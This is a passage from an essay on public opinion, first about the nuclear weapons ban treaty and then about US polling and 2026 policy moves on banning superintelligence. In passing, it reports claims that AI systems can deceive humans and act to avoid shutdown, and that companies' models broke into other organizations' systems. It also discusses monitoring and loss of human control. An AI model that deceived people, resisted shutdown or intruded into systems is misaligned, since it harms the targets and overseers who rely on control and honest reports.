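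Seventy-five states are 38 percent of the world's total, above the one-third mark at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading quickly. But they also thought that some states were critical, and a ban on nuclear weapons can hardly work if none of the states that own them join. The treaty's members have made a binding commitment that changes little for them. De Champchesnel (2021), in *The TPNW enters into force*, points out that under the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty all of them had already promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. The ban adds a commitment not to rely on another state's nuclear weapons for protection.

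Most of the umbrella states are democracies, so their voters are an obvious target for the treaty's supporters. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN), which won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize for its part in the treaty, has long said it wants to create a groundswell of public support.

### What the polls asked

ICAN commissioned many of the polls that it cites. In late 2020 the polling company YouGov asked about 1,000 people in each of six NATO countries whether their country should join the treaty. The question used the treaty's full name and described it as a UN treaty. ICAN (2021) reported very high support for joining in all six countries and single-digit support for staying out in most of them. In the Netherlands 78 percent said yes, according to the campaign site No Nukes (2021), and 68 percent wanted their country to be among the first NATO members to join even if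 the United States pressed it not to. An earlier YouGov poll for ICAN covered the four European Union countries that host American nuclear weapons. According to No Nukes, 72 percent favored signing in Italy, 71 percent in Germany and 66 percent in both Belgium and the Netherlands.

The main question is short and fair but incomplete. It mentions the United Nations, which many people like, but not NATO, which says it will remain a nuclear alliance as long as nuclear weapons exist.

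In September 2020 the Dutch polling company Kieskompas asked 1,603 adults to rate several conditions for joining the treaty separately. Only 13 percent agreed that the Netherlands should never join. The most popular option, at 59 percent, was joining once all the nuclear-armed states had, while 48 percent agreed with joining regardless of what other countries did. With a margin of error of about 5 points, support for joining regardless could still be a narrow majority, but it is far below 78 percent. Many Dutch people seem to want the treaty as many Americans wanted a freeze, on condition that the other side accepts it too. No nuclear-armed state has shown any sign of joining, so in practice a government that stays out is doing what these people asked for.

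Dutch campaigners helped bring their government into the treaty negotiations. In 2015 they collected more than 45,000 signatures for a parliamentary debate on a national ban. Parliament then demanded that the government take part in the negotiations, and it did, despite pressure from other NATO members to stay away. It was the only participant to vote against the treaty, which it said was incompatible with NATO membership, lacked solid verification and could undermine the Nonproliferation Treaty. Its position was also in line with its supporters' views, since 67 percent of people who backed the governing parties opposed joining alone.

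Americans are less enthusiastic about disarmament than the Dutch or the Japanese, although the results depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Americans Want a Nuclear-Free World* (Kafura 2020) reports that 66 percent told the Chicago Council, a foreign policy research group, that no country should be allowed to have nuclear weapons. A poll for the campaign group NuclearBan.US (2019) found weaker support for eliminating all nuclear weapons, with women (52 percent) and people aged 55 or over (53 percent) among the strongest supporters. Sponsorship by a campaign group evidently does not always raise the figures. The Chicago Council's question was also, in effect, about an ideal world, and some of the 66 percent must be among the Americans who would support a president who used nuclear weapons.

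### Testing a majority against its own government

These polls mostly catch people before anyone has argued with them. Two experiments in August 2019 tested what happens when the government does argue. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty*, surveyed 1,333 people in Japan, using quotas for age, sex and prefecture. Everyone read a paragraph about the treaty's aims and the number of countries that had negotiated it. One group then answered the question "Do you think Japan should join the Nuclear Weapon Ban Treaty?" Each of the other four groups first read one message against it:

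- *Security:* the treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella that protects Japan.
- *Institutions:* the treaty is weak and has no effective way of verifying disarmament.
- *Norms:* the treaty might damage the older rules in the Nonproliferation Treaty.
- *Social pressure:* 74 percent of people who had answered other questions as the respondent had were against the treaty. The researchers made this figure up and told respondents so afterwards.

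The first three messages are arguments the Japanese government actually makes. Among people who read no message, 75 percent wanted Japan to join the treaty, 17.7 percent did not and 7.3 percent were undecided. In every group that read a message, support was between 72 and 75 percent, and none of the differences was statistically significant.

Herzog, Baron and Gibbons (2022), in *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty*, ran a parallel experiment on 1,219 Americans and got a very different result. American support was 64.7 percent without a message and as low as 45.5 percent with one, according to *75 years after Hiroshima, here are 4 things to know*, an article by Gibbons and Herzog reprinted by Almendron. Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A Comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reran the analysis on the original data and added a breakdown by gender.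 The table shows the percentage-point change in support after each message.

| Message against the treaty | All Americans | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions | −19.1 | −17.1 | −21.9 |
| Security | −17.0 | −7.5 | −27.6 |
| Group pressure | −10.4 | −4.2 | −17.6 |
| Norms | −8.4 | +2.9 | −20.0 |

A single paragraph on either security or weak verification was enough to turn a clear majority into a minority. Women started out more favorable than men, at 72.3 against 57.9 percent, and moved further. (Daarstad and her co-authors make something of the men who became keener on the treaty after reading the norms message, but a rise of 2.9 points is well within the margin of error. Even the overall drop of 8.4 points is close to it.)

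The messages reduced Americans' support for the treaty but hardly changed their dislike of nuclear weapons. The most effective argument was that the treaty would not work. That argument has some basis. The treaty's text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), requires members to designate an international authority to verify the elimination of nuclear programs but does not say which one.

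Baron and his co-authors attribute the lack of change in Japanese opinion to a "nuclear allergy" that dates from 1945, and this is probably most of the explanation. But the Japanese government had already been criticizing the treaty in public for two years, so anyone its arguments could persuade may already have been among the 17.7 percent who opposed the treaty. Most Americans were probably hearing the arguments for the first time. The Japanese survey also began on 9 August, the anniversary of the bombing of Nagasaki, and national attention to the victims may have raised support. A poll by the broadcaster NHK the same year put support at 65.9 percent. With only about 270 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a drop of several points, though it is unlikely to have missed one as large as in the United States.

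Later polls suggest that events can weaken support more than the messages did. A poll by the news agency Kyodo and its members in the summer of 2026, reported in The Straits Times' *76% in Japan support upholding 3 non-nuclear principles*, found that 55 percent favored joining the treaty, down 5 points from a year before, and 42 percent were against. More than half of the opponents said the treaty would not lead to abolition. When the University of Tokyo research program ROLES let people answer "neither agree nor disagree" in 2025, 28 percent did so and about 52 percent were in favor. Because these surveys used different methods, only the 5-point fall can be properly compared, but the Japanese majority now looks a good deal smaller than it did in 2019.

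Even at its highest, public support for the treaty did not change the Japanese government's position. Baron et al. (2020) concluded that Japanese leaders could not avoid the treaty, and suggested that Japan might at least send a delegation to a meeting of its members. Japan did not send even an observer to the March 2025 meeting, according to the Nippon.com essay *Mixed Message*. Japan's legislators support the treaty much less than its voters do. APLN's *Grappling with the TPNW* reports that 71 percent of the public favored joining in 2021, compared with 28 percent of members of parliament. In early 2026, a group of atomic bomb survivors asked every member for their view. Only a fifth replied, none of them from the ruling Liberal Democratic Party, and 117 supported joining, according to Jiji Press' *117 Lawmakers Say Japan Should Join Nuclear Ban Treaty* (2026).

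Yet in the 2019 experiment, 72 percent of that party's supporters had favored joining the treaty. The low number of undecided people shows that most people have an opinion on it. Baron and his co-authors suggest this may also mean the treaty is highly salient in Japan, but a party that can ignore nearly three-quarters of its supporters and still govern has good reason to think they will not base their votes on the issue.

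### The "dictates of public conscience"

Supporters of the treaty also have a legal argument that public opinion matters even if governments ignore it. It rests on the Martens clause, named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. When the delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, Martens proposed a sentence to cover whatever the new rules left out. Under the modern version, in a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people in cases that no treaty covers remain protected by principles of international law derived from "established custom", "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience".

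The argument for grounding a prohibition in the clause starts from its listing of public conscience alongside custom. Public conscience must add something to custom, or the drafters would have had no reason to mention it. Petitions, polls and votes at the United Nations are evidence that the public conscience condemns a weapon that would kill hundreds of thousands of civilians. Using the weapon would therefore be unlawful even for a state that never agreed to a ban.

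Campaigners tested this in the 1990s, when the United Nations General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether the threat or use of nuclear weapons was ever lawful. They sent the Court millions of signed "declarations of public conscience". In its 1996 advisory opinion, the Court held that the Martens clause still applied, but used it to confirm that the ordinary laws of war cover nuclear weapons. It found that using them would generally break those laws, but could not decide whether a state could lawfully use them in self-defense when its survival was at stake. It also found no ban in customary law. In the Court's view, the General Assembly's resolutions showed a legal conviction beginning to form, but too many states still relied on deterrence for it to have become law.

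The main objection to the argument is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and custom requires a general practice that states accept as law. On this reading, the clause stops anyone from arguing that whatever a treaty omits is allowed, and it can help a judge interpret a vague rule, but it cannot create a new rule against the practice of the states concerned. Hart's account of officials supports this objection, because governments and judges settle what counts as international law and have not accepted opinion polls as a source of it.

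There is no agreed way to measure the "public conscience" that the Martens clause invokes, and a measure based on polls might weaken the case for a ban. A court that counted survey answers would have to include Americans who approve of a nuclear strike on Iran as well as Japanese who want their country to join the treaty. "Conscience" presumably means something steadier than a poll answer, but then someone has to decide which answers qualify. The clause is also part of the laws of war, so it applies to the use of a weapon and has very little bearing on possession.

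The treaty's preamble calls any use of nuclear weapons abhorrent to the dictates of public conscience. Its members have since promised to "harness the public conscience" to get every state to join, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Altered Nuclear Order in the Wake of the Russia-Ukraine War*. This makes public conscience a way to win governments' consent, even though the legal argument was supposed to make that consent unnecessary.

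### Stigma from outside

Many supporters accept that the treaty does not bind states outside it, but say that this was never its main purpose. The Strategist's *Nuclear norms and the UN ban treaty* (2017) describes the treaty as primarily intended to stigmatize nuclear weapons and so put pressure on the states that have them to disarm. According to ABC Color's *Los países del tratado antinuclear ofrecen diálogo a las potencias* (2026), the members agreed at the 2026 review conference to stigmatize possession by any state, and the conference president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said that the treaty's norms were already affecting the nuclear-armed states.

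Divestment is the most concrete evidence for this. The YouGov poll in the host countries found that 68 percent of Belgians did not want financial institutions to invest in nuclear weapons, and some institutions have stopped. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the big Dutch pension fund ABP announced that it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, even though the Netherlands had voted against the treaty. But Norway's government pension fund began excluding such companies in the mid-2000s, long before the treaty existed, so the treaty may have sped up a change that some investors were already making.

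Divestment also does little to reduce the number of weapons. When a fund sells its shares, someone else buys them, and the companies' customers are governments that pay whether or not a pension fund approves. A boycott would slow missile production only if it made borrowing much more expensive. Meanwhile, the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor itself reports that the nine nuclear-armed states are spending heavily to modernize and expand their arsenals, and that many umbrella states are participating more directly in nuclear activities.

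At the review conference, ICAN's president, Melissa Parke, cited as other evidence that Britain had just opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests and that France had extended compensation for the victims of its own. Both steps matter to the people concerned, and the conference may have influenced their timing. But a government can compensate people its tests harmed and still think it is right to have nuclear weapons.

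Finnemore and Sikkink's test for a norm was whether states that break it feel they owe an explanation. The nuclear-armed states criticize the treaty, but they mostly defend deterrence as legitimate and necessary, and they don't apologize for it. Their treatment of allies is better evidence that the treaty worries them. The United States pressed Japan and its NATO allies to stay out of the negotiations, and a former official quoted by Baron and colleagues recalled "persistent interference from the United States". This pressure suggests that the United States thought the treaty could influence its allies.

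In the 1950s, disapproval of using the bomb reached Eisenhower and Dulles partly through allied governments, whose bases and cooperation they needed. Allied governments today could pass on disapproval of possessing it in the same way. Nearly all of them now side with Washington, although most people in Japan and several NATO countries, when asked, say they want their country to join the ban treaty.

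## What Americans say about banning superintelligence

Support for what pollsters call a ban on superintelligence ranges from about a fifth of Americans to more than two-thirds. Each pollster makes up the rule it asks about because no treaty covers superintelligence, whereas pollsters asking about the nuclear ban treaty can describe an existing document.

In the summer of 2023, the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, found that 72 percent of American voters wanted to slow AI development and 8 percent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*. Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic wrote that the results seemed to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion". Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* reported that in the institute's September 2023 poll, 63 percent of voters said regulation should actively prevent superintelligence.

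### Who asked what

Several of the polls' sponsors want a particular answer. The Future of Life Institute released its autumn 2025 poll alongside a call to prohibit superintelligence. Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, ran the survey and reported the results in *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025). The institute published its own summary as *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

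The AI Policy Institute describes its research as independent, but in its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026), an official of the AI Policy Network, which calls for AI legislation, refers to "our polling". The institute published the full question wording of its June 2026 survey in *AI Toplines* (2026) and an analysis in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Data for Progress, a progressive pollster, polled people on a proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, reported the result.

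CBS News, Quinnipiac University and Politico sponsored three other polls from September 2026. The results appear in *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026), *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) and, for the Politico survey, *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (The Blaze, 2026). Just before the midterm elections, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) described a new survey released by Bryson Gillette.

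| Date | Sponsor | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sept–Oct 2025 | Future of Life Institute (campaigns for a ban) | 2,000 adults | Whether and when to develop "Superhuman AI" | 30% never; about 34% only once it is safe and controllable |
| June 2026 | AI Policy Institute (allied with a campaign for legislation) | 1,007 likely voters | Temporary ban on systems "more powerful than those currently in existence", or no regulation | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
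| June 2026 | The same | The same | The same ban, or mandatory "regulatory guardrails" | 21% ban, 66% guardrails |
| Sept 2026 | Data for Progress (progressive), in Common Dreams | Over 1,300 likely voters | Pause advanced AI temporarily and prohibit superintelligence permanently | 68% support, 25% oppose |
| Sept 2026 | Politico, in The Blaze | 2,064 adults | Pause AI development, or continue | 48% pause, 31% continue, 22% don't know |
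| Sept 2026 | CBS News with YouGov | 2,051 adults | Pace of AI development | Most would slow it; very few would stop it completely |
| Sept 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | Adults nationwide | Four options, including "stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" | 30% stop, 47% slow down |
| Sept 2026 | Bryson Gillette, in Mousicos | 1,000 registered voters | Companies building AI "smarter than humans at nearly everything" | 58% oppose |

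Of the questions listed here, only those from the Future of Life Institute, Data for Progress and Bryson Gillette were about superintelligence. The others were about AI in general, "powerful" AI, or anything stronger than today's systems. Someone who wants medical AI to advance quickly but doesn't want anyone to build superintelligence has no good way to answer a question about "AI development".

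Poll results seem to vary more with the alternatives offered to respondents than with the sponsors' interests. The lowest figure for a ban comes from a group allied with a campaign, while Quinnipiac, which has no evident stake, found that 77 percent wanted AI companies to stop or slow down.

### What the 64 percent wanted

The Future of Life Institute's figure of 64 percent combines people who would never allow superhuman AI with people who would allow it under certain conditions. Thirty percent of respondents said that nobody should ever develop it. The other 34 percent or so, by subtraction, would allow it after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 percent took an ambiguous position, and 16 percent wanted development to go ahead through normal business processes or as fast as possible. Before giving these overall positions, respondents read that superhuman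 AI would significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks, then rated some reasons for and against developing it.

The first group wants a ban with no end date, and the second wants a conditional ban, which lasts until AI passes a stated test. For now they want the same thing, since nobody has shown superhuman AI to be safe. They would disagree only once somebody claimed to have shown it, and it would then matter a great deal who judged the claim. Respondents most often wanted international scientific organisations to decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. National regulators came second, and the companies building it came fourth.

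The institute's publicity blurred the division. It announced that 64 percent thought superintelligence should wait until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. That is true in a sense, because anyone who wants it never built also wants it not built yet, but the announcement obscured the fact that nearly half of these people reject it outright. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, went further and said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". He was apparently counting everyone except the 5 percent who wanted it as quickly as possible, including the undecided and the roughly 11 percent who were content with normal business processes.

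Respondents also supported policies that don't fit together well. Asked about each approach separately, 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until it was proven safe (a different question from the one behind the 64 percent above). At least 37 percent must have supported both. Regulating advanced AI like software also ranked above the pause. People can support every cautious-sounding idea when they don't have to choose, so support for a pause is weak evidence that they prefer it to the other approaches.

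The report also scored respondents on how well they knew what AI can already do. Among high scorers, 72 percent said superhuman AI should be developed only once it is safe, or never, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. The Austrian government in the 1970s believed that people feared nuclear power because they knew too little about it, but in this survey the better-informed respondents were more cautious about AI. This result is partly circular, because respondents scored points for knowing that AI can deceive humans and act to avoid being shut down, which are obvious reasons to worry. People who worked with AI were much keener on it, and about half of AI and machine-learning workers supported unrestricted development.

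(Some answers are hard to take at face value. Twenty-three percent called the potential extinction of humanity a bad reason not to develop superhuman AI. Most of them were probably confused by the double negative.)

### One electorate, two majorities

The AI Policy Institute's survey shows most clearly how much answers depend on the alternatives offered, because it asked the same voters to compare three policies in pairs. Under *no regulation*, the law would hold users responsible for illegal acts and place no requirements on companies. Under the *ban*, nobody could build systems more powerful than today's until further research had proved them safe. Under *guardrails*, companies would have to meet safety and security standards for their most advanced models.

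Survey respondents preferred guardrails to no regulation by 78 to 8 percent. They also preferred a ban on superintelligence to no regulation, by 63 to 17 percent, but they preferred guardrails to a ban by 66 to 21 percent.

These answers are consistent, because a voter who ranks guardrails first, the ban second and no regulation last will choose the ban over no regulation but not over guardrails. At least 42 percent of the 1,007 people surveyed must have answered this way, since 63 percent chose the ban over no regulation and only 21 percent chose it over guardrails. The poll therefore supports both a campaigner's claim that a large majority of voters prefers a ban to leaving AI unregulated and an opponent's claim that two-thirds prefer something else to a ban.

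The institute concluded that support for the ban "reads like a refusal of the unregulated alternative". That seems right for most of the 63 percent, so whoever chooses the alternatives has considerable influence over the result. The Austrian ballot of 1978 likewise left out the People's Party's position, which was to allow nuclear power once it was shown to be safe. Many Americans say they want something similar for AI.

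The survey may still understate support for the ban, because it described the guardrails option as if the guardrails would work. Under that option, models would have to include protections that prevented them from helping to create bioweapons and from "evading human control". The main argument for a ban is that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this, and the institute's own report cites research that treats reliable shutdown as an open problem. A voter who took the description literally was choosing between safe AI now and safe AI later, and had little reason to choose later. Support for the ban might well be higher if voters were told that the guardrails might fail.

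The ban was also so broad that it would have stopped the next slightly better chatbot as well as a superintelligence. Voters who find that excessive might accept a narrower rule. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build systems smarter than humans "until they can demonstrate they can control them", which amounts to a conditional ban on superintelligence. At least 48 percent of voters must have both agreed with this statement and preferred guardrails to the broader ban.

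The 82 percent probably overstates support, though. Respondents were given no counterargument, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. Only 8 percent disagreed, which seems too low for a rule that could halt the main project of several of the country's largest companies.

Opposition was firmer in a parallel set of questions about data centers, the buildings full of computers that run AI. When the alternative was a local data center with no AI rules, 57 percent preferred no data center. When the alternative was a local data center with guardrails, 38 percent still did. Support for a data center ban thus fell 19 points, compared with 42 points for the ban on more powerful AI. Voters seem to have more settled views about local data centers than about AI that doesn't exist yet.

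### Pausing, prohibiting and opposing

The Politico poll didn't include guardrails as an option, yet support for a pause fell short of a majority. One reason is that 22 percent said they didn't know. Among people who gave an opinion, 61 percent chose the pause, compared with the 79 percent of AI Policy Institute respondents with an opinion who chose a ban over no regulation. Politico's alternative, "continue", is probably easier to accept than "no regulation", because people can continue something carefully.

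Data for Progress's 68 percent support is the best recent figure for a permanent ban, but it is hard to interpret because the poll asked about two measures together. The proposal would pause advanced AI until a new federal body set safety rules, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Someone who wanted the rules but had no opinion about a permanent ban could only support or oppose both. If the Future of Life Institute's split still holds, fewer than half of the supporters would have chosen a permanent ban on its own.

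Legislation usually comes in packages, however, and voters accept this one. Support was 72 percent among Democrats and 63 percent among Republicans, even though both sponsors are on the left. Common Dreams does not report whether Republicans heard the sponsors' names before answering, which matters because party loyalty helped decide the Austrian vote.

In Bryson Gillette's poll, 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligence. A respondent might hold that view and still trust a government laboratory to build it, or dislike the project without wanting a law against it. But the firm defined the technology and asked about it directly. The opposition it found is closer to a normative attitude, in Brennan and his co-authors' sense, than a preference between regulatory schemes would be. People who think companies ought not to build something may be ready to blame them for trying.

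### Adding a cost

The nuclear experiments tested Americans' reluctance to use the bomb by telling them how many soldiers would die if it wasn't used. The downside of a superintelligence ban that politicians mention most is that China might build superintelligence first.

In the AI Policy Institute's September 2023 poll, voters considered five versions of the argument that it is better for the United States to have superintelligence than for China to. Vox reported that a majority rejected every version. Three years later, CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China. CBS gave this as one reason so few wanted to stop AI altogether.

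Opinion may have changed in between, but the results could differ even if it hadn't. The 2023 questions were about superintelligence, while the CBS report was about AI in general. A person can reject a race to build the most dangerous kind of AI and still want American companies to lead in other kinds. The sponsor may also have influenced the results, since the institute had an interest in showing that the China argument failed.

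Most Americans may agree that their country should be ahead in AI without caring very much about it. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey from the last week of June 2026, 43 percent of adults called it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. In an October poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research centre, about eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China, as the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* reported.

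Ratings like these let people rate everything highly, but two other polls made them choose, with quite different results. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* reported that in December 2025, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI that managed the risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advances to stay ahead of countries like China. In March 2026, Napolitan News Service (2026) asked voters whether the bigger risk was letting companies develop AI with limited regulation or imposing strict regulation that might allow a country like China to become the world leader. Limited regulation was the bigger risk for 43 percent and strict regulation for 33 percent, while 23 percent were not sure.

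The careful side still led but no longer had a majority. People answering the Fox question could assume that America would stay ahead while being careful, but the Napolitan question included the possibility that caution might lose America the lead. The size of the drop means little, because the surveys differ in other ways too and the second gave people who found the question difficult an easy way to avoid choosing. But the direction is consistent with the nuclear experiments and with the freeze polls, in which support collapsed once the Soviet Union stood to gain.

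Even the Napolitan question was a weak test of support for a ban. Sagan and Valentino presented the downside of restraint as a fact, while the AI polls present China's victory as an argument that people can reject or as something that "might" happen. Someone who rejected "better us than China" in 2023 may have thought that China was far behind. For an equivalent test, pollsters would tell respondents that China will have superintelligence within two years unless America builds it first, and then ask whether they still want a ban.

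Support might survive this test better than the freeze did. A Soviet lead in missiles would have helped the Soviet Union, but a Chinese lead in superintelligence would help China only if China could control it. Mousicos reports that 61 percent of voters believe humans would keep little or no control over superintelligent AI, which means that, for them, winning the race gains nothing. Yet in the 2025 survey by Bryson Gillette, 59 percent called competition with other countries a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent called the danger of losing control a good reason not to. At least a quarter of respondents must have accepted both reasons, and many people evidently haven't decided which is stronger.

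Americans support international rules on AI, but less than they support domestic ones. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters about shared international safety standards, it told them that opponents thought China would go on developing AI without restrictions. Fifty-five percent supported the standards and 26 percent opposed them. Mandatory safety tests before release had 71 percent support in a question that also gave arguments on both sides.

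Some of the drawbacks mentioned in these polls are hardly drawbacks to most respondents. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 86 percent would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", but 77 percent of the same respondents wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most of them would welcome the delay. Asking about the promised benefits of superintelligence is a more serious test. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 67 percent agreed that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 58 percent said the same of ending disease, aging and death. Nearly two-thirds of respondents still wanted superhuman AI never built or built only once it was safe.

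### What holds from poll to poll

Very few Americans want companies to develop AI without rules, and the share varies little between pollsters. Given a choice between guardrails and no regulation, 8 percent chose no regulation. Nine percent opposed independent standards when Quinnipiac asked, and about one in ten voters told Fox that nobody should regulate AI. Quinnipiac also found that 91 percent thought it very or somewhat important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI.

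Support for human control looks equally firm. About eight in ten people supported it in both the AI Policy Institute's survey and the Associated Press poll, and Democrats and Republicans differed by only one point on whether companies should have to demonstrate control before building AI smarter than humans. That is about as much support as any policy could get in a divided country. But the principle of building only what people can control doesn't specify how strict the test should be, and companies could accept it as readily as their critics.

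A permanent ban on superintelligence gets much less support when people can choose something milder. Thirty percent favored it in the only question here that separated it from a conditional ban. More people would accept it in a package with other measures or prefer it to no rules at all. Two-thirds probably overstates how many people want a permanent ban, and 21 percent probably understates it, because the ban that got 21 percent covered far more than superintelligence.

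Public opinion has also been fairly steady. In March 2026, 57 percent told Blue Rose Research (2026) that AI was advancing too fast, and in October 64 percent told the Associated Press the same. However, 15 percent of the March respondents were not sure, while almost everyone in October chose one of the three speeds. Leaving out the unsure, the share was 67 percent in March and 65 percent in October, although several AI researchers had warned publicly between the two polls that the technology could kill everyone.

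### How much it matters to them

The number of Americans who fear that AI will destroy humanity depends on how strongly pollsters word the question. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 73 percent are very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. In an October 2026 poll for ABC News and The Washington Post, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

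Even voters who think AI is likely to make humanity extinct seldom treat it as a political priority. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, described a survey of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June. Twenty-seven percent of them thought extinction from AI was likely, and 25 percent thought so but did not put AI among their two most important issues. Only 6 percent of all voters surveyed put AI in their top two.

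That leaves about 2 percent who expected extinction and also ranked AI in their top two. They were roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, barely more than the share of about one in seventeen among all voters. Some may think politicians can do nothing about the danger, and others may have given a dramatic answer they did not fully believe. Salience could have risen since, as the survey came before the September warnings, and 74 percent in the AI Policy Institute's June poll expected AI to become a more important political issue.

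Most Americans favor a ban but also expect companies to develop superhuman AI anyway. In the 2025 Bryson Gillette survey, 67 percent thought it would be developed, and 23 percent thought that a government or the limits of the technology would prevent it. The most common answer was that it would be developed with minimal safeguards. These expectations matter because, in Bicchieri's account, people follow a norm only if they expect enough others to follow it.

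## What Congress, the White House and the companies have done about superintelligence

Polls in 2025 and 2026 found that most Americans oppose building superintelligence or want to wait until someone has shown it is safe. By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law against it, President Trump wanted America to build it first, and the leading companies were still developing more capable AI. But two legislators had introduced a bill to ban it, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for limits on their own industry, and both companies had paused or delayed training their most advanced models.

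### Calls for a ban and calls for a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing it. This is a conditional ban. The signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the former White House strategist Steve Bannon, President Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who once chaired the Joint Chiefs of Staff. It is an unusually mixed group, but these political and military figures had all left office, so their signatures did not commit anyone who could stop a company. (The statement gives the public an odd role. A majority that stayed opposed could keep the ban in force indefinitely, but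 only after somebody else had imposed it.)

Several current employees of AI companies also endorsed a ban, signing a statement of support when Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced their bill in September 2026, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Bernie Sanders bill would ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly, and that nobody should gamble on it. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking only for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome on the current path. These employees know the technology and risk more by speaking than a retired admiral does, but the people who control the companies still decide whether to build superintelligence.

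The heads of the companies have mostly said that they would slow down if others did. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other companies and countries had paused too. A month later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also backed an attempt to slow down, on a similar condition, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office. Bicchieri's norm-followers have the same kind of conditional preference, but anyone can profess it without having to act on it while the others carry on.

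In September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, but he did not call for a ban. In a second essay, on 30 November, he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports. He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that building it safely is possible. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

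A few hours later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, made a stronger statement. They wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future, and they asked other developers to make the same commitment (Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026)). Taken literally, this is also a conditional ban. But the same post, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, calls it imperative to keep building smarter AI.

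Altman and Brockman proposed a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, which the industry would raise as its safety methods improved. They argued that people could lose control even of a system that did what its makers intended, if its abilities went far beyond what they could understand. Before crossing the first limit, a company would have to show that it could still monitor its model's behavior. OpenAI wants to define the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity scores are hard to compare between laboratories and don't reflect the gains a model makes by reasoning step by step, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, and the company did not say who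 would enforce the limits.

This proposal might suit Americans who want a conditional ban, but it offers nothing to those who want a permanent one. It also leaves open who would judge the safety test. Amodei is more definite in his second essay, where he calls for laws that would let regulators block the training or release of models whose risks they find unacceptable (Barkha Mathur, Business Standard, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). He also wants independent evaluators inside the companies, with the same access as employees, and limits on using AI to develop more capable AI.

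### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, a Vermont independent who has twice run for president, first asked the companies to stop voluntarily. In August 2026 he wrote to Altman, Amodei and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, reminding them that each company had promised to stop or pause if its AI became too risky to control (Axios' *Sanders calls for AI development pause* (2026)). That summer all three companies had admitted that their models had broken into other organizations' systems. On 3 September Sanders and Casar, a Texas Democrat, said they would seek a law. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

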